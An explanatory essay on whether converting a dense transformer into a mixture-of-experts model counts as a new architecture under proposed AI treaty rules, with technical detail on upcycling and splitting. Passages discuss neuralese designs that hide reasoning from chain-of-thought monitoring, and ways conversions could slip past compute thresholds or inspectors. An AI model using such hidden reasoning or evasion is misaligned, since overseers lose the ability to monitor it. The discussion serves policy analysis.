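# Does converting a model to mixture-of-experts count as a new architecture? A test case for rules that restrict AI architectures

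## Background: model architectures and the rules that would restrict them

An AI model's architecture specifies which operations the model performs, in what order, and on arrays of numbers of what shape. The values in those arrays come from training and are not part of the architecture. Some proposals for slowing or supervising AI development contain an architecture rule, which permits, forbids or requires supervision of development depending on the architecture used. Applying such a rule requires determining whether two models have the same architecture, which is harder than it sounds. A good test case is a procedure that converts a dense transformer, a common kind of language model, into another kind, a mixture-of-experts model, without initially changing any of its outputs.

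### Parameters, training and the transformer block

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, most of them entries in large matrices, and current models have billions or more. Training sets the values of these parameters, which start out random. The training program runs the model on a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicted each token, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large body of text. Developers call this long first phase pre-training. Post-training follows, usually in shorter runs that teach the model skills such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems.

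The usual measure of training effort is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training a transformer takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters used on each token and D is the number of tokens. Training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes roughly 10²² FLOP. Training one with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens takes roughly 10²⁴. Both figures appear below as treaty thresholds.

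Most large language models today are transformers, after a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks built to the same pattern. Each block has two parts. The attention layer moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from the noun it refers to. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. In its plain form it multiplies the vector x by a matrix W₁ that stretches it, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂ that shrinks it back:

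MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

When an MLP expands a vector from 4,096 numbers to 16,384 and back, its two matrices hold about 134 million parameters per block, compared with about 67 million for a standard attention layer. The MLPs therefore hold most of a transformer's parameters.

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, several parallel MLPs, the experts, take the place of the single MLP in some or all blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them. A router, which is typically one small extra matrix, gives every expert a score for the token at hand. Under top-k routing the k experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a weight gᵢ that the router supplies:

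y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

With eight experts of the size above and k = 2, the layer stores about 1.07 billion parameters and uses about 268 million of them on each token. MoE models therefore have two parameter counts: total parameters (all that the model stores) and active parameters (those that process one token).

Engineers use the word "architecture" at several levels of detail. Asked for a chatbot's architecture, one engineer may say "a transformer", another may describe the block (dense or mixture-of-experts, and which variant of attention), and a third may give the layer count and vector length from the configuration file. Most current language models share a single architecture in the broadest sense of the word, but in the narrowest sense adding one layer creates a new one. Engineers can tell from context which sense is meant, but a treaty lacks that context.

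### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is one of the more detailed proposals that would restrict architectures. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, and contains a full draft treaty with commentary on each article. Artificial superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the scale of AI training, restricts research into better algorithms, and tracks AI chips to check compliance. A Coalition Technical Body would run the scheme, and an Executive Council, at first just the two countries, could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for the treaty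 does not yet exist, and they call their numbers best guesses.

Article II defines "methods used to create frontier models" with a list that begins with AI architectures, followed by optimizers, tokenizer methods, data curation, data generation, parallelism strategies and training algorithms. The definition also covers post-training methods. It excludes methods "that do not change the parameters of a trained model", such as prompting, which means choosing the words given to a finished model. The definition has no test for when one architecture differs from another.

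The phrase does not appear in the articles where one would expect it. Article IV, on training, refers to "AI methods and techniques", and Article VIII, on research, refers to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems". These articles cover architectures only if an architecture counts as a technique. That is surely the intended reading, since the definition of the approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist, comes directly after the definition that names architectures, but a developer with a good lawyer would still notice the gap.

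Article IV sorts training runs by their FLOP. Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, so the term includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training has a lower FLOP limit. This category is broader than usual because it also includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect.

| FLOP in the run | Pre-training of a new model | Post-training, including any training of a model that predates the agreement |
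|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Approval, monitoring, whitelisted techniques only | Approval, monitoring, whitelisted techniques only |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Approval, monitoring, whitelisted techniques only | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The upper limit is below the compute used to train the leading models of the time. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴, and both are MoE models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People already have copies of many of these, and Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty can stop them from running the copies. The 10²³ limit is meant to prevent "large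 modifications" through post-training.

To begin a training run in the monitored band, the state must submit a report with all the training code, access to the training data and a FLOP estimate. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and they also check that the code uses only techniques on the Whitelist. The Technical Body can approve in advance "small modifications" that the developer may make during training. It can also exempt activities it judges safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Nobody checks the techniques used in runs below 10²² FLOP, at least under this article.

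The Technical Body keeps the Whitelist and may change it, subject to the Council's veto. Its Director-General can change some limits immediately, for thirty days, when waiting would be a security risk. This emergency power covers the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. The Whitelist is not among them, so adding or removing an architecture would presumably have to follow the ordinary procedure.

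Article VIII requires officials to judge a technique's effect, whereas the Whitelist has inspectors compare a technique with a list. Restricted Research includes better ways of training general-purpose AI if they would "significantly" advance what models can do toward superintelligence, or "dramatically" cut the computation needed to build such systems. It also includes better AI chips and training methods that let developers work outside monitored facilities. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities. A Research Controls division classifies restricted work as either Controlled, which continues under monitoring, or Banned, which states may not conduct, fund, teach or publish.

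How large an effect must be for the ban to apply is less clear than the article suggests. The words "significantly" and "dramatically" suggest that research producing a modest gain would be allowed. But in their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would have to cover all research that might make AIs more efficient to train or more capable. Most architecture research produces modest gains, so whether it is banned depends largely on whether an official follows the article's wording or the commentary. The draft gives the Research Controls division the job of setting that boundary and revising it later.

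The two articles can give different results for the same piece of work. An unlisted architecture that performs no better than the old one fails the Whitelist test in any run above 10²² FLOP, but Article VIII seems to allow the research behind it. If someone makes a listed architecture much more efficient, an inspector checking it against the Whitelist might pass it while the work that improved it counts as Restricted Research.

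### A broader treaty text, and Plan A

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. The book's website has its own treaty text, with a wider research clause than MIRI's. Under *Article VIII*, restricted research includes any improvement to "the methods used to create frontier models" that would improve "model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". The clause has no qualifier such as "significantly" or "dramatically". Because it covers "deployment, or use", it would restrict a method that made a model cheaper to run without making it more capable or cheaper to train, which MIRI's clause probably would not.

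The book's treaty makes any more efficient architecture a restricted subject, however small the gain, if the methods used to create frontier models include architectures, as they do in MIRI's Article II. The treaty restricts research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning outright, whereas MIRI's draft restricts it only where it would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification. The book's clause also lacks MIRI's exemption for research on particular applications. The two provisions on chips are identical. Both texts let an official division later change what is restricted. Both are only proposals, so neither binds anyone.

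A later plan, "Plan A", takes a different approach. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026. In its announcement of the full scenario, titled *AI 2040*, the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios reported in *First look* that the plan centres on a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, which would delay superintelligence to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, the two governments would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can audit, then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability step by step.

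Plan A would set a ceiling on capability, but it mostly avoids listing permitted architectures in advance. Countries would instead see one another's research, object to what worries them and perhaps agree to ban it. One of the plan's authors, replying to a critic under the post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, said the group had debated how much structure to give the regulations and settled on research transparency, with nations otherwise handling things case by case. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic essay, summarizes the idea in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". A particular architecture could therefore be banned under Plan A, but only after someone had examined it and objected.

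The scenario names new architectures and better optimization algorithms as examples of a concern, discoveries that spread easily to covert projects. It favors regulation that steers companies toward progress that spreads less easily, such as huge libraries of training environments or algorithms that only help at large scale. This is a preference about kinds of research and doesn't define limits on any particular design. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, by one member of the team, raises the possibility of a variant that would hold capability down mainly by limiting compute instead of algorithms, and lists easier enforcement as one of its benefits.

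Transparency also has limits that matter for an architecture rule. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* describes research data centres with two databases. One is open to view and holds all code and all written model reasoning. The other holds model weights, activations, some datasets and some hyperparameters, and no human can inspect it directly. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses and training does not adjust, such as the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts layer. Outsiders might therefore see the code for such a layer but not know how many experts it has, if that setting is in the closed database.

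MIRI's later work does not resolve the matter either. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) builds on the 2025 agreement and asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI at all. He keeps the compute thresholds and says that restraining AI for more than a few months would require some research restrictions, but he sets aside their exact scope.

### What an architecture rule could be for

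People can want such a rule for different reasons, and the drafts do not always distinguish between them. Barnett says that governments would need largely the same machinery to steer AI development as to halt it, and gives requiring certain safety techniques as an example of steering. It helps to separate three purposes, because a change to a model can matter a great deal for one and not at all for another.

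The reason MIRI gives at length for restricting architectures is to limit capability at a given amount of compute. A cap on training FLOP limits capability only if the capability gained per FLOP stays constant, and historically it has risen. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, and that the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress. Barnett gives a range of published estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the low end, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²², the level below which MIRI's inspectors would not inspect training, in a little over four years. At the high end, it would take less than fourteen months. *Why a research ban?*, on the book's website, also argues that if powerful AI ever became trainable on consumer hardware, the measures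 needed to stop it would be far more onerous and would fail sooner.

This argument supports restricting anything that raises capability per FLOP. Better data or a better training algorithm can do that as well as a new architecture can, which is presumably why MIRI's definition of methods continues at length after its first item. Many new architectures also bring no gain. The natural test would be to measure the gain itself, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the trained system, but nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before someone trains it. They therefore use computation as a proxy for capability, and a list of approved techniques adds a second proxy.

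The Whitelist also serves the same purpose as a tripwire. If inspectors find a novel method in an approved training run, Scher and colleagues would take it as evidence that restricted research has gone on somewhere, even if the method doesn't improve capability. Methods that everybody knew before the agreement should not count as evidence, however useful they are, and mixture-of-experts layers were in common use well before November 2025.

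The purpose of a rule might instead be to keep safety evidence valid when AI systems design their successors. Developers learn about a model's safety by testing its behaviour, attacking it, examining its internals, and trying training methods that seem to make it better behaved. Their findings apply to the next model only to the extent that it resembles the one they studied. When humans design the models, there may be time to repeat this work for each generation. Scher and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which AI systems do the research and produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years. At that speed, safety studies might lag behind the models. Keeping the architecture fixed, or allowing only small changes to it, would remove one way in which a successor can differ.

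None of the proposals above states this as the reason for an architecture rule. The closest is a remark in *Introducing Plan A* about the AIs of the mid-2030s, which in the scenario reach the level of top human geniuses and stop there. Alexander writes that these would be close enough to current AIs that alignment techniques which "mostly-sort-of-work" now might do the same for them. He puts little weight on this. The plan's safety case rests on keeping the AIs inside guarded data centres, so it is meant to hold even if the techniques fail to transfer. His remark is also at least as much about the AIs' capability as their architecture, and two models with the same architecture can differ enormously in capability, so a fixed architecture is at best one of several conditions for the techniques to keep working.

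There is still a reason to apply the condition to the model being trained rather than to human researchers. As Barnett points out, restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can automate research. Inspecting a model's design at the data centre works the same way whether a person or an AI system came up with it.

The remaining purpose is to keep model reasoning readable. Many current models work through a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The architecture of an ordinary transformer gives some assurance that long reasoning will leave a trace in the text, because each token passes through a fixed number of blocks and the model must then emit a token before it can run the blocks again. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation it can perform without passing through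 a step that people can read. In an ordinary transformer, the fixed number of blocks keeps this depth low.

Other designs remove that limit. In one of them, called neuralese, the model feeds its internal vectors back into itself instead of writing words. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* compares a model that reasons in words to a person with short-term memory loss, who must keep writing thoughts down to make any progress. A neuralese model is like someone who can remember their thoughts, and so gets more done but leaves no notes. According to *What is neuralese?*, monitoring the chain of thought is imperfect but is one of the few ways to track a system's intent beyond its visible outputs. The same post relays a report in The Information, based on leaks, that OpenAI's Astra model may reuse some of its internal layers in a loop of this kind while still needing some natural-language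 text. The leaks are thin evidence about Astra's design, but they do show that companies may already be trying designs that raise this concern.

A rule for readability could be narrow. It would have to cover loops and hidden memory that let a model compute for longer without writing anything down, but it could ignore most other changes. For example, a new form of attention that halves the cost of training without changing the number of blocks should be restricted under a rule meant to limit capability, but not under a readability rule. A loop that adds hidden reasoning but no measurable ability would need to be restricted only under the readability rule.

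Converting a dense transformer to an MoE model is hard to classify under any of these rules. A developer takes a trained dense model, copies each of its MLPs several times to make experts, and adds a router that assigns the experts weights that sum to one. Because the experts are identical, any weighted mixture of them gives the same result as the original MLP, so the new model returns the same output as the old one for every input. But it stores several times as many parameters, in new arrays, and performs a new operation, routing. The conversion involves no optimization, so it is not a training run by MIRI's definition. When training resumes, the copies diverge and the model begins to compute a different function from the dense model. An inspector with a whitelist has to decide whether a new architecture appeared when the developer made the copies, at some later point in training, or never.

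## How a dense transformer is converted into a mixture-of-experts model

An inspector who has to say when a new architecture appeared first needs to know what the developer changed. Engineers have several ways of converting a dense model, and all of them replace a single MLP with the mixture-of-experts layer from the background section:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

The weight gᵢ(x) depends on the token's vector x, so two tokens can use different experts, or the same experts in different proportions. The transformer adds the sum y to the token's vector before the next block.

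The router turns its scores into weights with softmax, a function that converts a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on the company's training software, applies softmax to the scores of all the experts and then keeps the k largest results. Suppose softmax gives four experts weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With k = 2, the layer uses the first two, and their weights sum to only 0.7. If the router instead picks the two highest scores first and applies softmax to those alone, the weights are 0.57 and 0.43, which sum to one. The order of these two steps can determine whether a newly converted model gives the same answers as the dense one.

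### Sparse upcycling

The most direct method is sparse upcycling, which Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Upcycling* (2022). They wanted to reuse the computation that developers had already spent on dense models, and they tried the method on T5, a family of language models from Google, and on Vision Transformers, which classify images. The procedure starts from a checkpoint, meaning the saved parameters of a trained dense model:

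1. Set up a new model with the same number of blocks as the old one, and with blocks of the same shape.
2. Copy over the attention layers, the normalisation layers (which keep the vectors at a steady size), the embedding that turns tokens into vectors, and the output layer.
3. In some of the blocks, replace the MLP with an MoE layer and copy the old MLP into every expert. In the other blocks, copy the MLP as it is.
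4. Add a router with random starting values to each MoE layer.
5. Continue training, with the batch size, learning-rate schedule and weight decay of the original run.

By default, Komatsuzaki and colleagues converted half of the MLP layers (in the language models, those in every second block) and gave each new layer 32 experts. Everything in the new model except the router is copied from the old one.

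Along with the parameters, a developer can carry over the optimizer state, which is the set of running statistics the training program keeps on each parameter's recent updates. Doing so helped the vision models but made no difference to the language models. The developer also has to decide how many layers to convert. More MoE layers and more experts give the model more capacity, but they tend to cause a larger drop in quality right after the conversion. In the vision models, the drop was largest when the layers nearest the input were converted.

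It may seem odd that there is a drop at all, if the experts are exact copies. The reason is in the router's weights.

### When the converted model computes the old function

Suppose every expert is the same MLP, E. The layer formula then simplifies:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) E(x) = (Σ gᵢ(x)) × E(x)

If the chosen weights sum to one, y equals E(x) whichever experts the router chose. Suppose the old MLP would have returned the vector (2, −1) for some token, and the router picks two experts with weights 0.7 and 0.3. The first contributes (1.4, −0.7) and the second (0.6, −0.3), which sum to (2, −1). Every later layer therefore receives the same input as before, and the converted model gives the same output as the dense one for any text, apart from small rounding differences.

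With weights of 0.4 and 0.3, the same layer returns (1.4, −0.7), which is 30% too small. The shortfall can be much larger. A router with random starting values gives all its experts fairly similar scores, so if the softmax runs over 32 experts, each gets a weight of roughly 1/32, and two together get about 1/16. Each converted layer then adds only about a sixteenth of the output that later layers were trained to receive, and the model's predictions get worse until further training corrects for this.

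Komatsuzaki and colleagues tried to prevent this by normalising the weights, which means dividing each one by their sum. In their example, three experts have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0.6, so the normalised weights are 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. Normalising makes the new model exactly equivalent to the old one for every token that at least one expert processes. In most of these models each expert picks a fixed number of tokens, so some tokens may get no expert, and the layer returns zero for those. Letting the experts take more tokens makes this rarer.

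Normalising helped the upcycled vision models, but the language models did slightly worse with it. After a million steps of further training, the language models predicted missing text with 70.8% accuracy without normalisation and 70.7% with it. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, they averaged 79.3% without and 78.8% with. Komatsuzaki and colleagues saw a similar loss in MoE language models trained from scratch, so it probably has little to do with conversion. They suggest it may come from the decoder, the half of T5 that writes the output, where they used ordinary top-k routing. They kept normalisation only for the vision models, so the original recipe for language models doesn't guarantee that the new model starts out computing the old function.

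*Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders of softmax and selection on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Selecting first preserves the dense model's function because the weights sum to one. The paper cites Mixtral, an open MoE model, as an example of this order. But it also reports consistently better results from running the softmax first, possibly because the size of the router's weights then carries information that is lost when selection comes first. Selecting first also fails when only one expert is selected (k = 1), since the softmax of a single score is always one and training can't adjust the router through it.

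Developers thus have a reason to give up exact equality at the start, and many will. This is awkward for any rule that treats a conversion leniently because it preserves the original model's function. Whether a conversion qualified would depend on how the developer scaled the router's weights, and further training largely erases the effect of that choice. In the vision experiments, models with ordinary top-k routing started clearly behind those with normalised weights but eventually caught up.

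### Conversion by splitting

Sparse upcycling makes a model several times larger. Conversion by splitting keeps the total number of parameters almost the same, because it cuts the existing MLP into slices and uses them as experts.

In the plain MLP, W₂ σ(W₁x), the function σ treats each entry of the stretched, intermediate vector separately, so the entries don't affect one another until W₂ adds up their contributions. A developer can therefore sort them into N groups. Slice i consists of the rows of W₁ that produce the entries in group i and the columns of W₂ that use them, and

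MLP(x) = Σ W₂⁽ⁱ⁾ σ(W₁⁽ⁱ⁾x), summed over all N slices

This is an exact identity. For example, suppose the intermediate vector after σ is (3, 0, 1, 0), and W₂ multiplies these entries by 2, 5, −1 and 4 and adds the results. The output is 6 + 0 − 1 + 0 = 5. If the developer cuts the vector in half, the first slice gives 6 and the second gives −1, which still add up to 5.

Skipping the second slice to save computation gives 6, which is off by one. If all its entries had been zero, skipping it would not have changed the result. Splitting relies on slices often being zero or nearly so. Komatsuzaki and colleagues recount that MoEfication, an early version of the method, grew out of the observation that only a small fraction of the intermediate entries are nonzero for most inputs. MoEfication groups the entries and learns to pick the groups that matter for each input. A later method, LLaMA-MoE,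 splits the MLPs and then continues pre-training so that the model can adapt to the missing slices. Many current models also use smooth functions for σ that rarely give exact zeros, so skipping a slice in these models nearly always introduces some error.

To preserve the original function, the router weights must sum to one if the experts are identical copies, but must each equal one if the experts are slices, because each slice supplies a different part of the output. An upcycled model with suitable weights computes the original function until training resumes, even though it skips most of its experts. A split model computes that function only while every slice is active, which saves no computation, and it starts to deviate as soon as the developer lets it skip some slices, even before any training.

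Both methods normally leave attention unchanged, but *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) extends splitting to the four matrices through which an attention layer passes its inputs and outputs. These matrices have no σ, so there are no near-zero entries to skip. The method therefore replaces each matrix with a small MLP that is about the same size and uses about as much compute, and trains the MLP to approximate the matrix. It then converts these MLPs too, so each block ends up with five MoE layers, four of them inside attention. The way attention compares tokens stays the same, but the function changes slightly even before any routing begins, because the small MLPs approximate the old matrices imperfectly.

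### Starting with many small experts

Recent MoE models tend to use many small experts instead of a few full-sized ones. To convert a dense model into this form, a developer has to combine the two methods by slicing the MLP and then copying the slices. He et al. first tried the straightforward version, cutting each MLP into 8 slices, copying every slice 8 times to get 64 experts, and routing each token to 8 of them. The model's loss, its average prediction error, was very high and never came back down to the dense model's level.

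They give two causes. The first is that the router has to pick exactly one copy of each slice. If it picked 8 of the 64 experts at random, it would do this only about 0.4% of the time. Otherwise, some slices would appear more than once and others would be missing. The second is the scale of the weights. If the router selects experts before applying the softmax, their weights sum to one, so each slice gets about an eighth of the weight it needs. If the softmax comes first, each slice gets about a sixty-fourth.

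Megatron Core, the training software that NVIDIA described in a March 2026 report, now includes the solution to the selection problem. The report illustrates the method with an MLP cut into two slices, A and B, with two copies of each slice and two experts active per token. The developer gives the router one set of random values for the first copy of A and another for the second, then repeats both sets for the copies of B. The first copies of A and B therefore always get identical scores, as do the second copies, so the router picks one A and one B whichever pair scores higher.

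According to NVIDIA, the output is then the same as the dense model's, but this is true only after rescaling. Ethan He and colleagues, who developed the method, give a toy example in which the router's probabilities are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The layer returns 0.3A(x) + 0.3B(x), which is 0.3 times the old MLP's output, A(x) + B(x). Their rescaling formula assumes that all four probabilities are about a quarter, so it multiplies the output by four.

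They make this correction by scaling the experts' matrices instead of the output. In their larger model, σ sets negative entries to zero and squares positive ones, so multiplying W₁ by s multiplies the intermediate vector by s². Multiplying W₂ by s as well multiplies the output by s³ in total. To enlarge the output fourfold, they therefore multiply each matrix by the cube root of four, about 1.59. In the toy example, the result is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 times the dense output, which is closer than before but still 20% too large. The error varies from token to token with the router's probabilities, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling is not exact. They also tried multiplying the layer's output by a constant or by a number that training could adjust, but neither worked well.

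Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Marco-MoE*, used a similar correction to turn Qwen3-0.6B, a small dense model from Alibaba, into two multilingual MoE models. In the smaller one, each MLP has an intermediate vector of 3,072 entries and each expert has 384, so there are eight slices. If the router gives the eight slices equal weights that sum to one, the layer's output is an eighth of the dense model's, and multiplying it by eight would make the two match. *Marco-MoE* instead multiplies each of the expert's matrices by two, the cube root of eight.

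Their claim that this preserves the numerical integrity of the dense model is too strong. These are gated MLPs, which have three matrices, and one of the three feeds a smooth nonlinear function. Doubling the input to such a function doesn't generally double its output. For example, an entry whose gate receives an input of 1 becomes 9.6 times as large, and one whose gate receives −1 becomes 3.5 times as large, when both should grow eightfold.

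The error doesn't seem to matter much in practice. When Jiang and colleagues trained models with and without the scaling on 100 billion tokens, the scaled version had fewer sudden jumps in its loss, and both ended with similar loss. The error does matter for a rule, though, because "computes exactly the same function" describes full-sized copies with normalised weights well but small experts only roughly.

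### How identical experts come to differ

Immediately after sparse upcycling, the experts are identical. They diverge because the router sends them different tokens. Each training step adjusts an expert based only on the tokens it processed, in proportion to the weight the router gave the expert for each token. Two identical experts that always received the same tokens with the same weights would get the same adjustments and stay identical. The router's random starting values are enough to prevent this.

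The router gets little training signal at first. When the experts are identical and the weights sum to one, shifting weight from one expert to another changes neither the output nor the prediction error. The router can learn which expert works best for which token only once the experts differ slightly. Training also usually includes a load-balancing term, which penalizes sending far more tokens to some experts than to others. In experiments by He and colleagues, some experts went unused without this term, and the model stopped improving early. An expert that receives no tokens isn't updated, so it is unlikely to become useful later.

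How far the experts move from the original MLP depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Developers usually lower it over the course of pre-training. He and colleagues converted a model with about two billion parameters and trained it on about a tenth as many tokens as the dense model had seen. They then measured the cosine similarity between each expert and the original MLP, where 1 means that the two sets of weights point in the same direction. When they kept the learning rate at its low final value, the similarity stayed close to 1, as it typically does when a developer fine-tunes a dense model. When they raised the rate back toward its earlier peak, the similarity fell to between 0.6 and 0.7, and the model reached a lower loss. Both runs started from the same converted model and kept the same architecture.

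Some developers make the copies differ from the start instead of waiting for training to separate them. Jiang and colleagues argue that identical experts specialise poorly, so they use a method called Drop-Upcycling, which randomly picks some of the intermediate entries in each copy and replaces the weights attached to them with random numbers that have the same mean and variance. The evidence that such methods help is mixed. Komatsuzaki and colleagues added random noise to the copies and found that a little had almost no effect and a lot did harm. In a two-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues replaced half of the expert weights with random values and saw no improvement. Jiang and colleagues trained on about five trillion tokens, many times more than in that experiment, so the benefit may only appear in longer runs.

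Making the experts different from the start usually makes the model's predictions differ from the dense model's. *SPRI* (Shan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in a small speech-translation model. It used KL divergence to measure the difference from the dense model. KL divergence is zero when two models give identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more.

| How the developer makes the experts | Distance from the dense model (KL divergence) | Difference among the experts |
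|---|---|---|
| Plain copies | 1.64 | 0.01% |
| Copies with added noise | 1.64 | 2% |
| Copies with some weights replaced (Drop-Upcycling) | 4.93 | 99.99% |
| One full copy plus small corrections (SPRI) | 0.12 | 88.02% |

Plain copies should have a distance of zero, as proved above, but the distance in the first row is nonzero because every MoE model in this comparison also has a shared expert. This expert processes every token and is itself a copy of the old MLP. The layer therefore adds the old output from the shared expert to the same output from the routed experts, and returns twice the correct amount.

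SPRI, the method that Shan and colleagues propose, avoids the doubling. The shared expert keeps the old MLP, and the routed experts begin as corrections to it. The developer builds these corrections from different parts of one of the MLP's matrices, so the experts differ from one another, but the corrections are so small that the model stays close to the dense one. An engineer could reasonably describe the result as the old model with some additions.

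### Experts that don't begin as copies

The experts can also be trained separately before they are combined. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of Meta's dense model Llama-2 7B and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. They then merged the three copies with the original model. In each layer, the four models' MLPs became four experts, and they averaged all the other weights, including those for attention. They added a new router and trained the combined model on another 80 billion tokens. Sparse upcycling is the special case of this method that omits the separate training.

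For comparison, Sukhbaatar and colleagues also made a sparsely upcycled model from the same Llama, with four identical experts and two active per token. Its architecture looks the same as that of the model with separately trained experts, but the two start out quite different. With normalised router weights, the upcycled model initially computes the same function as the original Llama. The model with separately trained experts has averaged attention weights that none of its four parent models had, and its experts produce different outputs from the first token, so in general it never computes the same function as any parent.

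Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would begin to check a training run's techniques at 10²² FLOP. The longest of the three runs used 210 billion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb comes to about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Together the three runs come to nearly twice the treaty's threshold, but because they were separate, none of them reaches it by this estimate.

In another variant, the experts have no weights of their own. *MASKerade* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) freezes the original MLP. Each expert is a mask, an array of ones and zeros that determines which of the MLP's connections to use. The main version has four masks, each of which keeps two out of every four neighbouring weights. The router picks two masks for each token and takes a weighted average of the two results. Two passes through half of the connections take about as much arithmetic as one pass through the full MLP.

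Training adjusts the router and a hidden score behind each mask entry. The masks initially keep mostly the largest weights, with some noise so that they differ. This gives a much lower initial loss than random masks, but each expert still lacks half the connections, so the model doesn't start out computing the same function as the original model.

The masks in MASKerade are hard to classify as either architecture or parameters. Their entries are learned values in an array, which makes them parameters by the definition in the background section. But the entries also determine which connections exist, which many engineers would call architecture. An inspector who compared only the frozen weights before and after training would find no difference.

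### Converting back to a dense model

A mixture-of-experts model can also be converted to a dense one. Right after sparse upcycling, the experts are identical, so the developer only has to keep one and delete the router and the other copies. Averaging the experts' weights gives the same result. Once training has made the experts different, neither method is exact, and the developer has to find a dense MLP that approximates a layer that uses different experts for different tokens.

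In *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested 350 ways of converting an MoE model into a dense one. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, of which 8 are active. They score the experts for importance and select some of them. The best version selects eight, favouring experts that differ from one another, and joins them side by side into one MLP. Each expert's intermediate vector has 768 entries, so the new MLP's has 6,144. This reverses the splitting of a dense MLP into experts and relies on the same identity. The attention layers, embeddings and normalisation layers carry over unchanged.

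If the router had always chosen these eight experts with the same weights, the new MLP could reproduce the old layer exactly, because each weight could be built into its expert's matrix. But the router's weights depend on the token, and Kim and colleagues point out that fixed scaling factors can't reproduce this variation. The conversion also discards the other 120 experts in each layer. To recover some of the lost quality, Kim and colleagues use distillation, which trains the dense model to match the MoE model's predictions, on up to about four billion tokens. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier dense model, OneS, whose developers combined the experts' knowledge and then used distillation. OneS kept 61.7% of the MoE model's benefits on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and 88.2% on language tasks.

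The same survey describes a method for vision models in which the developer trains the model with MoE layers, then averages each layer's experts into a single MLP and uses the model in its original dense form. Only the training code or intermediate checkpoints would show that the model had MoE layers during training.

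## Whether the converted model has a new architecture

An inspector who has to decide whether a converted model has a new architecture needs a test. At least six are plausible. Each compares a later model with an approved dense one, and three cases show how they differ:

- A fresh conversion is a sparsely upcycled model before any further training. In each converted layer it has eight identical experts, two of them active per token, and router weights that sum to one.
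- A trained conversion is the same model after long training, when its experts have become different.
- A fine-tuned dense model is the approved model after a little more training, with nothing added to it.

The fine-tuned model is a control. Nobody thinks fine-tuning creates a new architecture, so a test that classifies the fine-tuned model as a new architecture must be measuring something other than architecture.

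| Test | What the inspector asks | Fresh conversion | Trained conversion | Fine-tuned dense model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name or code | Does it have a different label or program? | Depends on the software | Depends on the software | Same |
| Computation graph | Does it perform new kinds of operation? | New | New | Same |
| Function | Does it give different outputs? | Same | New | New |
| Reachable functions | Could training now produce functions that the old design could not represent? | New | New | Same |
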